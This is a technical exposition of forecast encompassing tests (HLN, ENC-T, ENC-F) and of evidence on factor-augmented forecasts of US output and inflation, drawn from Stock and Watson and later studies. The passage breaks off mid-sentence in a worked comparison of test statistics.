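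Forecasts from non-nested models can each deserve some weight, even with no estimation error, because each may use information that the other lacks. Suppose growth depends on two unrelated series, one contributing a variance of 0.3 and the other 0.1, and two forecasters each see a different one. The forecaster with the weaker series is much less accurate, but that forecast should still get a weight of 0.25. Combining the forecasts lowers the better forecaster's MSE by 0.025, whereas a single regression on both series would lower it by 0.1. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, explains Granger's 1989 argument that averaging forecasts uses information less efficiently than pooling the information itself.

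A forecast can also get a positive weight without adding any information. Clements gives an example from Bates and Granger's 1969 article, which introduced this way of combining forecasts. A straight trend line and an exponential one were used to forecast the output of Britain's gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. The squared errors summed to 263.3 for the straight line and 84.4 for the exponential, but giving the straight line a weight of 0.16 reduced the total to 78.8. The exponential forecasts were too high on average and the straight-line forecasts too low, so combining them offset one bias with the other. Correcting each forecast for its own past average error reduced the exponential's total to 77.0, and no positive weight on the straight line could then reduce it further. A forecaster can guard against this by adding a constant to the regression of $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$.

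### From conditional efficiency to encompassing

Nelson in 1972 and Granger and Newbold in 1973 called a forecast "conditionally efficient" with respect to a rival if the best combination of the two gave the rival no weight. Granger and Newbold wanted forecasts from large econometric models to meet this standard against forecasts built only from past values. They thought greater accuracy alone was too easy a test, because the economists using the large models had extra information. Their standard required the large model to encompass the time-series forecast, which is the reverse of the hypothesis that an autoregression encompasses a factor model.

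The term "encompassing" comes from a broader principle in econometrics, that a good model should account for what its rivals can explain. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, applied it to forecasts. Economists had been judging large macroeconomic models by many criteria, including political and aesthetic ones, and the usual specification tests could be infeasible for models of that size. An encompassing test needs only the forecasts and the outcomes. Their test regresses one model's forecast error on the other model's forecast. If the second forecast helps to explain the first model's errors, it contains information that the first model missed.

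Ericsson argued in *Parameter Constancy, Mean Square Forecast Errors, and Measuring Forecast Performance* (1991; journal version 1992) that a low MSE is necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient. The formula connecting the MSEs is consistent with this. A benchmark that encompasses another forecast must have the lower MSE, but the benchmark in the 1.00 and 1.01 example has the lower MSE and does not encompass its rival. Ericsson's test regresses $e_1$ on $e_1-e_2$, so the coefficient is $\lambda$.

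Fair and Shiller preferred to regress the outcome on both forecasts and leave the weights free. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, set the three regressions side by side, each with a constant $a$ to allow for bias:

| Version | Regression | The benchmark encompasses if |
|---|---|---|
| Chong and Hendry | $e_1 = a + b f_2 + \text{error}$ | $b = 0$ |
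| Ericsson | $e_1 = a + \lambda(e_1 - e_2) + \text{error}$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
| Fair and Shiller | $y = a + b_1 f_1 + b_2 f_2 + \text{error}$ | $b_2 = 0$ |

These conditions can disagree. Suppose the benchmark always forecasts deviations from average growth that are twice as large as they should be, while the rival stays near the average and varies only at random. Averaging the two roughly halves the benchmark's deviations, so $\lambda$ is close to one half even though the rival contains no information. The other two regressions correctly give the rival a coefficient of zero. Clements and Harvey found a similar disagreement for probability forecasts that made poor use of their own information. For forecasts from fitted models, all three conditions agreed in the cases they examined.

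An autoregression estimated by least squares is closer to the second situation. With plenty of data, its error is uncorrelated with its own forecast. If the errors also average zero, then $E[e_1 f_2] = E[e_1(f_2 - f_1)] = E[e_1(e_1-e_2)]$, so the first two conditions in the table are the same.

The tests still differ in power. Suppose the 1.00 and 1.01 example has 336 independent forecasts, and the larger model's forecasts have a variance of 0.5. If the usual large-sample approximations hold, the t-ratio in Ericsson's regression will average about 1.6, so a one-sided 5% test will reject in roughly half of all samples. In Chong and Hendry's regression it will average only about 0.5, because $f_2$ shares most of its variation with $f_1$, and that shared variation cannot help explain the benchmark's errors. *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models* (Clark and McCracken,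 1999) also reports simulations with nested models in which Chong and Hendry's test was less powerful than the alternatives based on $e_1(e_1-e_2)$.

### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold test

The natural way to test $\lambda = 0$ is to regress $e_1$ on $e_1-e_2$ by least squares and look at the t-ratio. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, found that this t-ratio is unreliable when forecast errors are not normally distributed.

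The ordinary standard error assumes that the residual is no larger in months when the forecasts are far apart than when they are close. Jointly normal errors satisfy this under the null, because uncorrelated jointly normal variables are independent. With fatter tails, both forecasts also tend to miss badly in the months when they differ most. For example, if the errors follow a joint Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, then in large samples the true variance of the estimated $\lambda$ is twice what the ordinary formula gives. A one-sided test at the nominal 5% level would then reject a true null about 12% of the time.

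The alternative now known as the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold (HLN) test works directly with the encompassing condition. For each of the $P$ forecasts, the forecaster computes

$$c_t = e_{1t}(e_{1t} - e_{2t})$$

and tests whether its mean is zero. Diebold and Mariano had proposed the same approach for equal accuracy in 1995, using the difference in squared errors, $e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2$, in place of $c_t$. Because the test estimates the variance of $c_t$ from $c_t$ itself, it allows for months in which the gap and the errors are both large.

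The variance also has to allow for the correlation between the errors of overlapping forecasts. For optimal forecasts $h$ periods ahead, this correlation lasts at most $h-1$ periods, and the test therefore uses

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j,$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the sample variance of $c_t$ and $\hat\gamma_j$ is its sample covariance with its own value $j$ periods earlier. With $\bar c$ as the mean of $c_t$, the statistic is

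$$\text{HLN} = \sqrt{P + 1 - 2h + \frac{h(h-1)}{P}}\;\frac{\bar c}{\hat\omega}.$$

Without a correction, the square root would contain only $P$. Because $\hat\omega^2$ tends to be too small, the extra terms reduce the statistic to compensate. They lower it by about 3% for 336 forecasts of 12-month growth and by 29% for 40. As a further small-sample precaution, the forecaster compares the result with the Student's t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal. The forecaster rejects encompassing only for large positive values.

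The four-period table given earlier, with one-step errors, shows the arithmetic, although four forecasts are far too few for a real test. The values of $c_t$ are 0.50, 0.75, −0.25 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.50 and $\hat\omega$ is 0.468, so the statistic is $\sqrt{3} \times 0.50/0.468 = 1.85$. The 5% critical value with three degrees of freedom is 2.35, so the test does not reject. The uncorrected statistic is 2.14, which would exceed the normal critical value of 1.645. The estimated $\lambda$ is 2.0, well outside the range from zero to one, a sign that four observations are too few to estimate it precisely.

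### Where the test runs into trouble

At long horizons the variance estimate can be negative, because the formula gives full weight to covariances that are hard to estimate from a short sample. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six periods ahead and got negative estimates about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight, but rarely with 64. These figures are for the test of equal accuracy, but those for the encompassing test were very close.

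Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, but that makes the statistic infinite, so the encompassing test would reject automatically whenever $\bar c$ is positive. Not rejecting in such cases is safer but reduces the test's power. For forecasts more than one step ahead, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse got the best results from a variance estimator that cannot be negative, which Coroneo and Iacone had recommended for tests of equal accuracy. The R package *ForeComp* (2026) offers several such estimators for comparing accuracy, alongside the older version with t critical values.

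Volatility that rises and falls over time can make $c_t$ correlated over more than $h-1$ periods, and the variance formula then needs extra lags.

The test is robust to fat tails only if $c_t$ has a finite variance. The errors can have a finite variance without $c_t$ having one, because $c_t$ is a product of errors. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that when the condition fails, a Diebold-Mariano test with an intended size of 5% can reject a true null as often as 70% of the time, and a larger sample does not help. Their theory applies to any test of whether such a series has a mean of zero, including the encompassing test. They recommend taking critical values from the same statistic computed on many shorter stretches of the data. The problem is most likely with asset returns, exchange rates and volatility, and is less of a concern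 for employment forecasts.

The HLN test also takes the forecast errors as given, ignoring estimation error in the coefficients of the models that produced them. In 1998, West and McCracken developed regression tests that account for this estimation error when the models are not nested. West (2000), in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing*, found that the usual procedures can also be very inaccurate when neither model encompasses the other, so that the true weight lies between zero and one. This matters to a forecaster who wants a confidence interval for $\lambda$ as well as a test of whether it is zero.

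The normal limit behind the HLN test applies only to forecasts from non-nested models, which is the most important restriction for a factor-augmented autoregression. The factor model nests its benchmark, so if the factor is useless, $c_t$ is close to zero in every period and the usual critical values are generally wrong.

### Encompassing and Granger causality

One series Granger-causes another if its past helps to predict the other, given the other's own past. Economists usually test this by estimating the larger model once on the whole sample and checking whether the coefficients on the added series are zero. For the factor-augmented autoregression, this tests $\beta = 0$. If the relationship is stable, that hypothesis is equivalent in the population to the encompassing hypothesis, $\lambda = 0$, because the factor cannot improve the forecast when $\beta$ is zero, and $\lambda$ is one when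 $\beta$ is not zero.

In a real sample they can easily differ. The factor in the 1.00 and 1.01 example explains 2% of the variance that the autoregression leaves unexplained. With 445 independent months, a full-sample regression would give its coefficient a t-ratio of about 3, which is strong evidence that $\beta$ is not zero. Forecasts of the last 336 months that use the factor could still have an MSE 1% above the benchmark's, because the forecaster has to estimate $\beta$ from fewer observations at each date. A factor that predicted well in the 1960s and not at all afterwards could also have a significant coefficient over the whole sample but contribute nothing to later forecasts.

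Clark and McCracken cite Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who argued that forecasts of data not used in estimation are closer to the spirit of Granger's definition because the definition concerns prediction. The full-sample test uses every observation to estimate the coefficient, which usually gives it more power if the relationship is stable. The result of the out-of-sample test depends on whether the forecaster could have used the relationship at the time.

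## What a single factor has added to forecasts of output and inflation

In Stock and Watson's 2002 study, adding one factor to an autoregression barely improved 12-month forecasts of output and employment, but it cut the mean squared error of inflation forecasts by 23% to 36%. Adding a second factor greatly improved the output and employment forecasts but brought no further gain for inflation. The inflation result looks weaker in data since the mid-1980s, especially against better benchmarks than an autoregression.

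### Eight targets, 1970–1998

Four of the eight targets measured real activity: industrial production, personal income less transfer payments, manufacturing and trade sales, and nonfarm employment. The other four were price indexes. For the real series, the forecast variable was growth over the next 12 months. For the price indexes, it was inflation over the next 12 months minus inflation in the latest month, and the lags in the equation were monthly changes in inflation.

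The table shows the results of Stock and Watson's test, which added one or two factors from all 215 series to an autoregression. They used only the factors' latest values and chose the target's lags by BIC. The weight is the estimated $\lambda$ on the factor model's forecast when that forecast is combined with the autoregression's. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Target, 12 months ahead | One factor: relative MSE | One factor: weight | Two factors: relative MSE | Two factors: weight |
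|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.06 (0.11) | 0.27 (0.34) | 0.63 (0.25) | 0.76 (0.14) |
| Real personal income | 1.03 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.41) | 0.78 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.14) |
| Real manufacturing and trade sales | 0.98 (0.06) | 0.63 (0.46) | 0.53 (0.24) | 0.93 (0.15) |
| Employment | 1.01 (0.09) | 0.49 (0.24) | 0.77 (0.13) | 0.82 (0.15) |
| Consumer prices | 0.64 (0.15) | 1.14 (0.14) | 0.67 (0.14) | 1.07 (0.13) |
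| Consumption deflator | 0.77 (0.12) | 0.96 (0.16) | 0.83 (0.09) | 0.83 (0.14) |
| Consumer prices less food and energy | 0.71 (0.17) | 1.25 (0.23) | 0.72 (0.17) | 0.97 (0.19) |
| Producer prices | 0.76 (0.16) | 0.95 (0.24) | 0.77 (0.15) | 0.93 (0.23) |

For consumer prices, one factor reduced the typical error from about 2.1 percentage points to 1.7. For industrial production, two factors reduced it from about 4.9 to 3.9.

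The weights on the factor model's forecasts add information to the relative MSEs. For production with one factor, the weight of 0.27 is less than one standard error from zero. This weight and the relative MSE together imply that even the best combination, chosen with hindsight, would have lowered the benchmark's MSE by only about 1%. For consumer prices, the weight of 1.14 is one standard error above one, so there was little reason to keep the autoregression's forecast in the combination. For employment, the weight of 0.49 is about two standard errors above zero, although the factor model was no more accurate than the benchmark.

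For production with two factors, the weight on the factor forecast is 0.76, which is more than five standard errors above zero, but the relative MSE is only one and a half standard errors below one. A weight of one half would mean the two forecasts are equally accurate, and 0.76 is less than two standard errors above that. It is therefore much easier to show that the factor forecast should get some weight than that it is more accurate.

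The standard errors for the relative MSEs follow a theory that West published in 1996 for models that are not nested, but the factor model nests the autoregression. They are a reasonable guide to the noise in the results if the factors matter, but not a valid basis for testing whether the factors matter. Dividing a weight by its standard error and comparing the result with a normal table is not a valid test of this either.

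### Other horizons, and choosing the number of factors

The pattern for prices was similar at other horizons. With one factor, the relative MSEs for the four indexes ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 at six months and from 0.60 to 0.73 at 24 months. In 11 of the 12 combinations of price index and horizon, the one-factor model also beat all three other rivals: a three-variable autoregression, a model based on the unemployment rate and a model built on eight leading indicators. The exception was producer prices at 24 months, where the leading indicators did better. The leading indicators were a demanding comparison because Stock and Watson had picked them partly for their past success over the same decades.

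For the real series, one factor helped slightly at six months, with relative MSEs between 0.91 and 0.99. At 24 months, they ranged from 0.97 to 1.12. With two factors, they ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 at six months and from 0.65 to 0.88 at 24 months.

No forecaster in 1970 would have known to use one factor for prices and two for output. The study also used BIC to choose from one to 12 factors at each forecast date, which is closer to what a forecaster could have done at the time. The relative MSEs for the price indexes were then 0.71, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.82, all worse than with one factor. For employment the relative MSE was 0.99, compared with 0.77 for two factors, so almost all of the gain disappeared. For production it was unchanged at 0.63. The worse results are probably due to BIC's tendency to select too many factors. Using one factor for inflation avoids this problem, but part of its apparent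 advantage comes from choosing the number of factors with hindsight.

### Why one factor helped with inflation but not output

The study does not test why the two groups of targets differ, but one interpretation is that the first factor helped forecast inflation because it was the only measure of real activity in the equation. Economists have long expected inflation to rise when the economy is running above its normal level and to fall when there is slack, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. An autoregression of industrial production, however, already contains recent growth in production, so the first factor, which mainly reflects output and employment, would largely duplicate its lags.

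The second factor reflects interest-rate spreads, unemployment and capacity utilization. Spreads reflect financial conditions, and the other two describe how much room the economy has to grow. Past growth in production is a poor substitute for this information, which might explain why the second factor improved forecasts of the real series so much.

Forecasts made without the lags give this account some support. For the real series, the relative MSEs with one factor and no lags were 1.03, 1.01, 0.98 and 1.01, almost the same as with the lags, so the factor could replace the series' own past values. For the price indexes, the factor was useful when added to the lags but was a very poor replacement for them. Dropping the lags raised the relative MSEs to between 1.55 and 2.76.

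The figures for the real series could also mean that neither past growth nor the first factor can predict growth a year ahead, in which case the two would still look interchangeable. A forecast of constant average growth would help to separate this explanation from the earlier one, but the published comparison does not include such a forecast. Boivin and Ng's success in forecasting real activity from price, money and financial series favors the earlier explanation.

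The single factor's failure to forecast output well may partly reflect how that factor was built. The second factor explained only 8.5% of the panel's variance but was evidently more useful for output than the first. A single composite built specifically to forecast output might have captured much of the second factor's information, but the study did not test one.

### An activity index and the Phillips curve

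Stock and Watson (1999), in *Forecasting Inflation*, started from the Phillips curve, which usually predicts the change in inflation from the unemployment rate and past inflation. They replaced unemployment with other measures of activity, and eventually with a single factor from 61 series on output, employment, sales, consumption, housing, inventories and orders. They used BIC to choose how many lags of this factor to include, up to 11, so the model often had more than one coefficient on it.

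The forecasts were of 12-month inflation for 1970–1996. The table below gives the activity-factor model's MSE relative to those of two rivals. The paper reports the autoregression's MSE as a multiple of the factor model's, so the third column gives the reciprocals of the published figures. The last column gives the weight on the factor model's forecast when it is combined with the autoregression's.

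| Inflation measure and period | MSE relative to unemployment model | MSE relative to autoregression | Weight against autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 1970–83 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.22 (0.14) |
| Consumer prices, 1984–96 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.63 (0.25) |
| Consumption deflator, 1970–83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 (0.17) |
| Consumption deflator, 1984–96 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 (0.26) |

The activity factor forecast inflation better than either the autoregression or unemployment alone in both periods, but its advantage over the autoregression for consumer prices shrank from 45% in the first period to 11% in the second. Unemployment alone improved on the autoregression by about 21% for consumer prices in the first period, but in the other three cases it ranged from 6% better to 2% worse. Much of the factor's gain therefore came from measuring activity with many series. The factor model also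 did better when Stock and Watson forecast the level of inflation instead of its change, with the autoregression's MSE between 15% and 63% higher.

Individual indicators were less dependable. A consumer price equation using help-wanted advertising had an MSE 21% below the unemployment model's in 1970–83 but 18% above it in 1984–96. The purchasing managers' index, a survey measure of manufacturing conditions, was the only indicator that beat a factor from the full set of series for both inflation measures in the first period, but it lost most of its advantage over the unemployment model in the second. With the factor, a forecaster in 1983 would not have had to pick the best indicator, a choice that could easily have gone wrong.

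They then tried to improve on the activity factor's forecast by combining it with forecasts from other factors, built from interest rates, money or the full set of indicators. They estimated the weights at each date from earlier forecasts. The MSE rose in 15 of 16 cases, by as much as 44%, and fell by only 1% in the other. A combination can never be worse than the activity forecast alone if it uses the best weights in hindsight, but it can be much worse if the weights are estimated from a short record, which limits the practical value of a positive $\lambda$.

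The number of series in the activity index differs between the working paper and the published article. The working paper's abstract gives 61, the number of series in its index. The published abstract gives 168, which is the number of indicators the article tried one at a time, according to *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts* (Stock and Watson, 2008). The published activity factor used the 85 of these indicators that measured real activity.

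### Inflation since the mid-1980s

Stock and Watson were much less optimistic in their 2008 survey. They concluded that forecasts of inflation based on real activity had been "episodic", sometimes better and sometimes worse than a good forecast from past inflation alone.

The turning point was a 2001 article by Atkeson and Ohanian, which compared 264 versions of the Phillips curve with a simple forecast that inflation over the next four quarters will equal inflation over the past four. The Phillips curves used either unemployment or the Chicago Fed's index. Over 1984–1999, their root mean squared errors were 0.99 to 1.94 times the benchmark's, so even the best version was only 1% more accurate. This is compatible with the 1999 results. The simple forecast also beat the autoregression over that period, so the activity factor could improve on an autoregression and still be no better than repeating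 the past year's inflation rate.

For the survey's own comparison, Stock and Watson evaluated 192 forecasting procedures on five US inflation measures, using quarterly data from 1953 to early 2008. Their main benchmark splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise, and lets the volatility of each change over time. Its forecasts can therefore respond quickly to new data when inflation is drifting, and respond little to most quarterly changes when inflation is stable. Activity-based forecasts beat this benchmark while inflation was falling in the early 1980s, but there was little or no sign that they beat it on average over the later periods. Using the Chicago Fed's index did not help either.

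When one activity measure was forecasting well, many others were too. Whether to use an activity measure at all mattered more than which one. A better composite therefore won't help much in periods when activity as a whole is a poor predictor of inflation.

Some later factor studies did find large gains, but a large gain can reflect a weak benchmark. Inoue and Kilian (2008) used a single factor to forecast consumer prices 12 months ahead over 1983–2003, with a root mean squared error 0.80 times that of an autoregression. This is a relative MSE of 0.64, the same as in the 2002 study. The survey attributes this surprisingly good result to a weak autoregression and to the inclusion of 1983. Autoregressions did particularly badly in 2001–2007, when their MSEs for overall consumer inflation were typically more than 30% above the trend model's. A factor model that reduced the autoregression's MSE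 by 20% in those years would still have been slightly worse than the trend model.

Some later studies found that factor models improve forecasts. Gavin and Kliesen (2008) found that factor forecasts of inflation over 1983–2007 beat both a 12-lag autoregression and the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast, with relative MSEs of roughly 0.77 to 0.90. Eickmeier and Ziegler (2006) pooled 46 studies of output and inflation and found that factor models generally beat small models. The inflation results alone included 19,819 relative errors, but the benchmark varied across studies, so the average is hard to interpret.

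The lack of gains in recent decades may also be partly chance. Clark and McCracken (2006) concluded from simulations that much of the poor record of one kind of Phillips curve could occur even if the underlying relationship were stable. Stock and Watson point out that the years 1990–2003 contain only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter forecasts. They also suspected that practical forecasters would lower their inflation forecasts if they learned that unemployment was about to jump by two percentage points, regardless of the average results. If activity matters mainly in deep recessions, an evaluation covering two calm decades is unlikely to detect its effect.

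The 2002 targets may also have been unusually favorable to factor models. In Stock and Watson's 2012 comparison, five factors gave almost no gain over a four-lag autoregression for the median series one quarter ahead. Gains on particular series could still be large, but gains close to the 2002 figures are unlikely for a new target.

### Recent comparisons on FRED-MD

Recent studies often use many more factors than one. Boot and Keijsers (2025) forecast 127 series from FRED-MD over 1980–2023. Every equation contained a constant and four lags of the target, to which they added principal components, a ridge regression on the remaining predictors, or random combinations of those predictors. They chose the number of components, up to 50, based on past forecast errors. Their monthly results compare the three methods with one another but give no MSEs relative to an autoregression, so they show which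 method worked best but not how much the additional predictors improved the forecasts.

Shortening the estimation window shifted results toward principal components most for output, income and prices. For one industrial production series, the test statistic comparing ridge with principal components went from 1.30 in favor of ridge with the longest window to 1.40 in favor of principal components with the shortest. Neither figure is significant at the 5% level, so this reversal is not necessarily strong evidence of a real difference. But for consumer prices of durable goods, principal components was significantly better with short windows.

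Principal components uses some patterns in the panel in full and discards the rest, while ridge regression keeps a fraction of each and shrinks the less prominent ones most. Boot and Keijsers explain why this difference can matter when a series' idiosyncratic part is correlated over time. A pattern of pure noise might then rank second in the panel and a useful factor third, so a forecast with two components would miss the useful factor. A forecast with only one component is even more exposed to this problem.

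Park and Oh (2025), in *A Data-Adaptive Factor Model Using Composite Quantile Approach*, compare factor models with an autoregression. They forecast the US unemployment rate one to six months ahead over 2010–2019, using 127 FRED-MD series and a rolling window of 120 months. They tried ordinary principal components, factors that track a chosen quantile of each series (such as its unusually low values), and composite factors that fit several quantiles together. The reported MSEs relative to the autoregression were as follows:

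| Added to the autoregression | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight principal components | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Seven composite-quantile factors, equal weights | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| One factor for the 1% quantile | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| One factor for the 99% quantile | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.01 |

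Eight principal components improved on the autoregression at every horizon, by 7% to 24%. The composite-quantile factors did even better at horizons of two months or more. Both results benefit from some hindsight, because Park and Oh chose the number of factors using the whole sample through 2019. The decade was also one long expansion, and they left out the pandemic because it disrupted the short-term forecasts.

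The figures reported as MSEs may be root mean squared errors. An MSE of 0.160 for the autoregression one month ahead would mean a typical error of 0.4 percentage points, yet the unemployment rate seldom moved by more than 0.2 points in a month during that decade. If the figures are root mean squared errors, eight principal components would reduce the MSE at three months by about 42%, instead of 24%.

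The two one-factor models did worse than the autoregression throughout, but their results are little evidence about an ordinary diffusion index, because their factors track extreme values in the panel and the first principal component tracks its average movements. The study did not test that component alone. Unemployment is a measure of real activity, so the 2002 results would suggest that most of the gain came from the components after the first.

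## Testing when the autoregression is a special case of the larger model

When the factor's coefficient $\beta$ is zero, the usual t-ratios for comparing a factor-augmented autoregression with its benchmark are no longer normally distributed. Normal critical values therefore give the wrong rejection rate for a useless factor. A forecaster can instead use critical values made for nested models, or correct the larger model's MSE so that normal critical values are roughly right.

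### Why the usual t-ratio fails

If $\beta$ is zero and both models use their true coefficients, they make the same forecast every month, so $e_1 - e_2$ is always zero and has no variance. When the coefficients are estimated, the forecasts differ only because the estimate of $\beta$ is not exactly zero.

The simplest case shows what this does to the test. Let the target be pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$, let the benchmark always forecast zero, and let the larger model forecast $\hat\beta_t F_t$, where the factor has variance one. With $t$ months of data, the typical error in $\hat\beta_t$ is $\sigma/\sqrt t$. If $\sigma$ is one, the two forecasts typically differ by 0.1 after 100 months and by 0.01 after 10,000. The series behind the HLN test is

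$$c_{t+1} = e_{1,t+1}(e_{1,t+1}-e_{2,t+1}) = y_{t+1}\,\hat\beta_t F_t,$$

which shrinks at the same rate. Its mean and the standard error of that mean shrink together, so their ratio neither vanishes nor explodes.

That is not enough to make the ratio normal. The usual argument requires the variance of $c_t$ to converge to a positive constant. Here the variance is proportional to $\hat\beta_t^2$, which can be several times larger in one sample than in another, however long the samples are.

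The denominator of the t-ratio also depends on the same data as the numerator. If $\hat\beta_t$ is positive and new data increase it, then $F_t y_{t+1}$ has mostly been positive, and so has $c_t$. A large positive sum therefore tends to come with a large $\hat\beta_t$ and a large denominator, which limits the ratio. When new data move $\hat\beta_t$ back toward zero, the sum is negative and the denominator is small. This shifts the distribution of the t-ratio to the left of the normal, so a one-sided test with normal critical values rejects a true null too rarely. Clark and McCracken found that this problem disappears if the forecaster estimates the coefficients only once, because data from the forecast period then don't affect $\hat\beta$.

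With true coefficients, the combination weight is one if the factor matters. If it does not, the forecasts coincide and any weight gives the same result, so the convention is to call it zero. Weights in between come from estimation error. In the simple case, if $\hat\beta$ comes from $R$ months of data,

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \sigma^2/R}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the weight is 0.5 for $R = 100$ and 0.8 for $R = 400$. A weight of 0.5 means the two forecasts are equally accurate, so after 100 months, using the factor at full weight would not improve the forecast on average, even though the factor matters. For nested models, tests of encompassing and tests of equal accuracy have the same null hypothesis, $\beta = 0$, but they can differ greatly in their power to detect a factor like this one.

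### The test statistics

Clark and McCracken studied three encompassing statistics for one-step forecasts. With $\bar c$ as the mean of $c_t$ over the $P$ forecasts, and bars for other averages over the same forecasts, they are

$$\text{ENC-T} = \sqrt{P-1}\;\frac{\bar c}{\sqrt{\overline{(c_t-\bar c)^2}}}, \qquad
\text{ENC-REG} = \sqrt{P-1}\;\frac{\bar c}{\sqrt{\overline{(e_1-e_2)^2}\;\overline{e_1^2}-\bar c^2}},$$

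$$\text{ENC-F} = P\,\frac{\bar c}{\text{MSE}_2}.$$

ENC-T is the HLN statistic without its small-sample correction. ENC-REG is the t-ratio from Ericsson's regression of $e_1$ on $e_1 - e_2$, without a constant. ENC-F, originally called ENC-NEW, was new. It divides by the larger model's MSE, which stays close to the variance of the target's unpredictable part instead of shrinking to zero.

McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, had already treated equal accuracy in this way, with

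$$\text{MSE-F} = P\,\frac{\text{MSE}_1-\text{MSE}_2}{\text{MSE}_2}.$$

The corresponding t-ratio, MSE-T, is the Diebold-Mariano statistic.

To see what ENC-F looks like under the null, go back to the simple case. Let $S_t$ be the running sum of the products $F_s y_{s+1}/\sigma$. It is a random walk, and the coefficient estimate is roughly $\sigma S_t/t$. Dividing the sum of the $c_t$ by $\sigma^2$ gives the sum of $(S_t/t)(S_{t+1}-S_t)$. In large samples, this becomes

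$$\text{ENC-F} \;\to\; \int_{R/(R+P)}^{1} \frac{W(s)}{s}\,dW(s).$$

Here $W$ is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and time is rescaled so that the whole sample runs from zero to one. The term $W(s)/s$ corresponds to the coefficient estimate at date $s$, and $dW(s)$ to the next piece of data. The integral adds up their products over the forecast period. When the factor is useless, the current estimate cannot predict the next piece of data, so the integral has mean zero. For one added regressor, its variance is $\ln(1+P/R)$.

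With several added regressors, the limit is a sum of independent integrals, one for each regressor. It does not depend on the target's variance or autoregressive coefficients, so the same tables apply to every series. The limit of ENC-T and ENC-REG is the same integral divided by the square root of $\int W(s)^2/s^2\,ds$, which reflects the average squared coefficient estimate.

MSE-F converges to twice the ENC-F integral minus $\int W(s)^2/s^2\,ds$. The subtracted term cannot be negative, so a useless factor makes MSE-F negative on average. With $k$ useless regressors, the mean is $-k\ln(1+P/R)$. For one factor with $R = 109$ and $P = 336$, the sample sizes of the 2002 study, the mean is about −1.4, or an expected relative MSE of only 1.004 for one-month forecasts. But with 20 useless regressors and $P/R = 50$, McCracken's 95th percentile is about −64, so a test at the 5% level could reject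 in favor of the larger model even though it had the higher MSE.

### Critical values

Clark and McCracken computed the critical values by drawing 5,000 sets of long random walks and evaluating the integrals on each. These are their values for one added regressor and an expanding estimation window:

| $P/R$ | ENC-T, 10% | ENC-T, 5% | ENC-F, 10% | ENC-F, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.056 | 1.422 | 0.335 | 0.520 |
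| 0.2 | 1.002 | 1.360 | 0.473 | 0.744 |
| 0.4 | 1.005 | 1.338 | 0.685 | 1.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.955 | 1.331 | 0.984 | 1.584 |
| 2.0 | 0.939 | 1.322 | 1.280 | 2.085 |
| 3.0 | 0.937 | 1.329 | 1.442 | 2.374 |
| 5.0 | 0.922 | 1.336 | 1.609 | 2.685 |

The ENC-T critical values also apply to ENC-REG. They are well below the standard normal critical values of 1.282 and 1.645 and change little with $P/R$. The ENC-F critical values rise about fivefold from the top of the table to the bottom, because a longer forecast period adds more terms to the sum. An ENC-F of 1.5 is significant at the 5% level when $P/R$ is 0.4, but not at the 10% level when $P/R$ is 5.

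Every added coefficient counts as a regressor, so a factor entered with its latest value and three lags adds four. At $P/R = 1$, the 5% critical values are then 1.463 for ENC-T and 3.007 for ENC-F.

In theory, ENC-T and MSE-T become normal if the forecast period is very short relative to the estimation period. Clark and McCracken (2005), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, suggest using normal critical values only when $P/R$ is about 0.1 or less. Five years of forecasts would then require another 50 years of data for the initial estimates, and few economic series are that long.

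The tables also assume that the forecaster estimates both models by least squares and forecasts one step ahead, and that the variance of the errors does not depend on the predictors. This theory does not cover a factor model estimated by ridge regression.

### A case in which the tests disagree

In the earlier example, the benchmark has an MSE of 1.00, the larger model has an MSE of 1.01 and their errors have a covariance of 0.98. Suppose these are sample figures from $P = 120$ one-step forecasts, made after an initial estimation period of $R = 300$, so that $P/R = 0.4$. The mean of $c_t$ is 0.02 and the mean squared gap between the forecasts is 0.05.

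| Statistic | Calculation | Value | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENC-F | $120 \times 0.02/1.01$ | 2.38 | 1.079 |
| ENC-REG | $\sqrt{119} \times 0.02/\sqrt{0.05 - 0.0004}$ | 0.98 | 1.338 |
| MSE-F | $120 \times (1.00-1.01)/1.01$ | −1.19 | 1.298 |

ENC-F rejects the null easily. ENC-REG does not reject it even at the 10% level, where the critical value is 1.005. MSE-F is below −0.34, its average under the null, so it gives no evidence that the factor helps.

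The three statistics treat the gap between the forecasts differently. The sum of squared gaps, divided by the larger model's MSE, is 5.94, and

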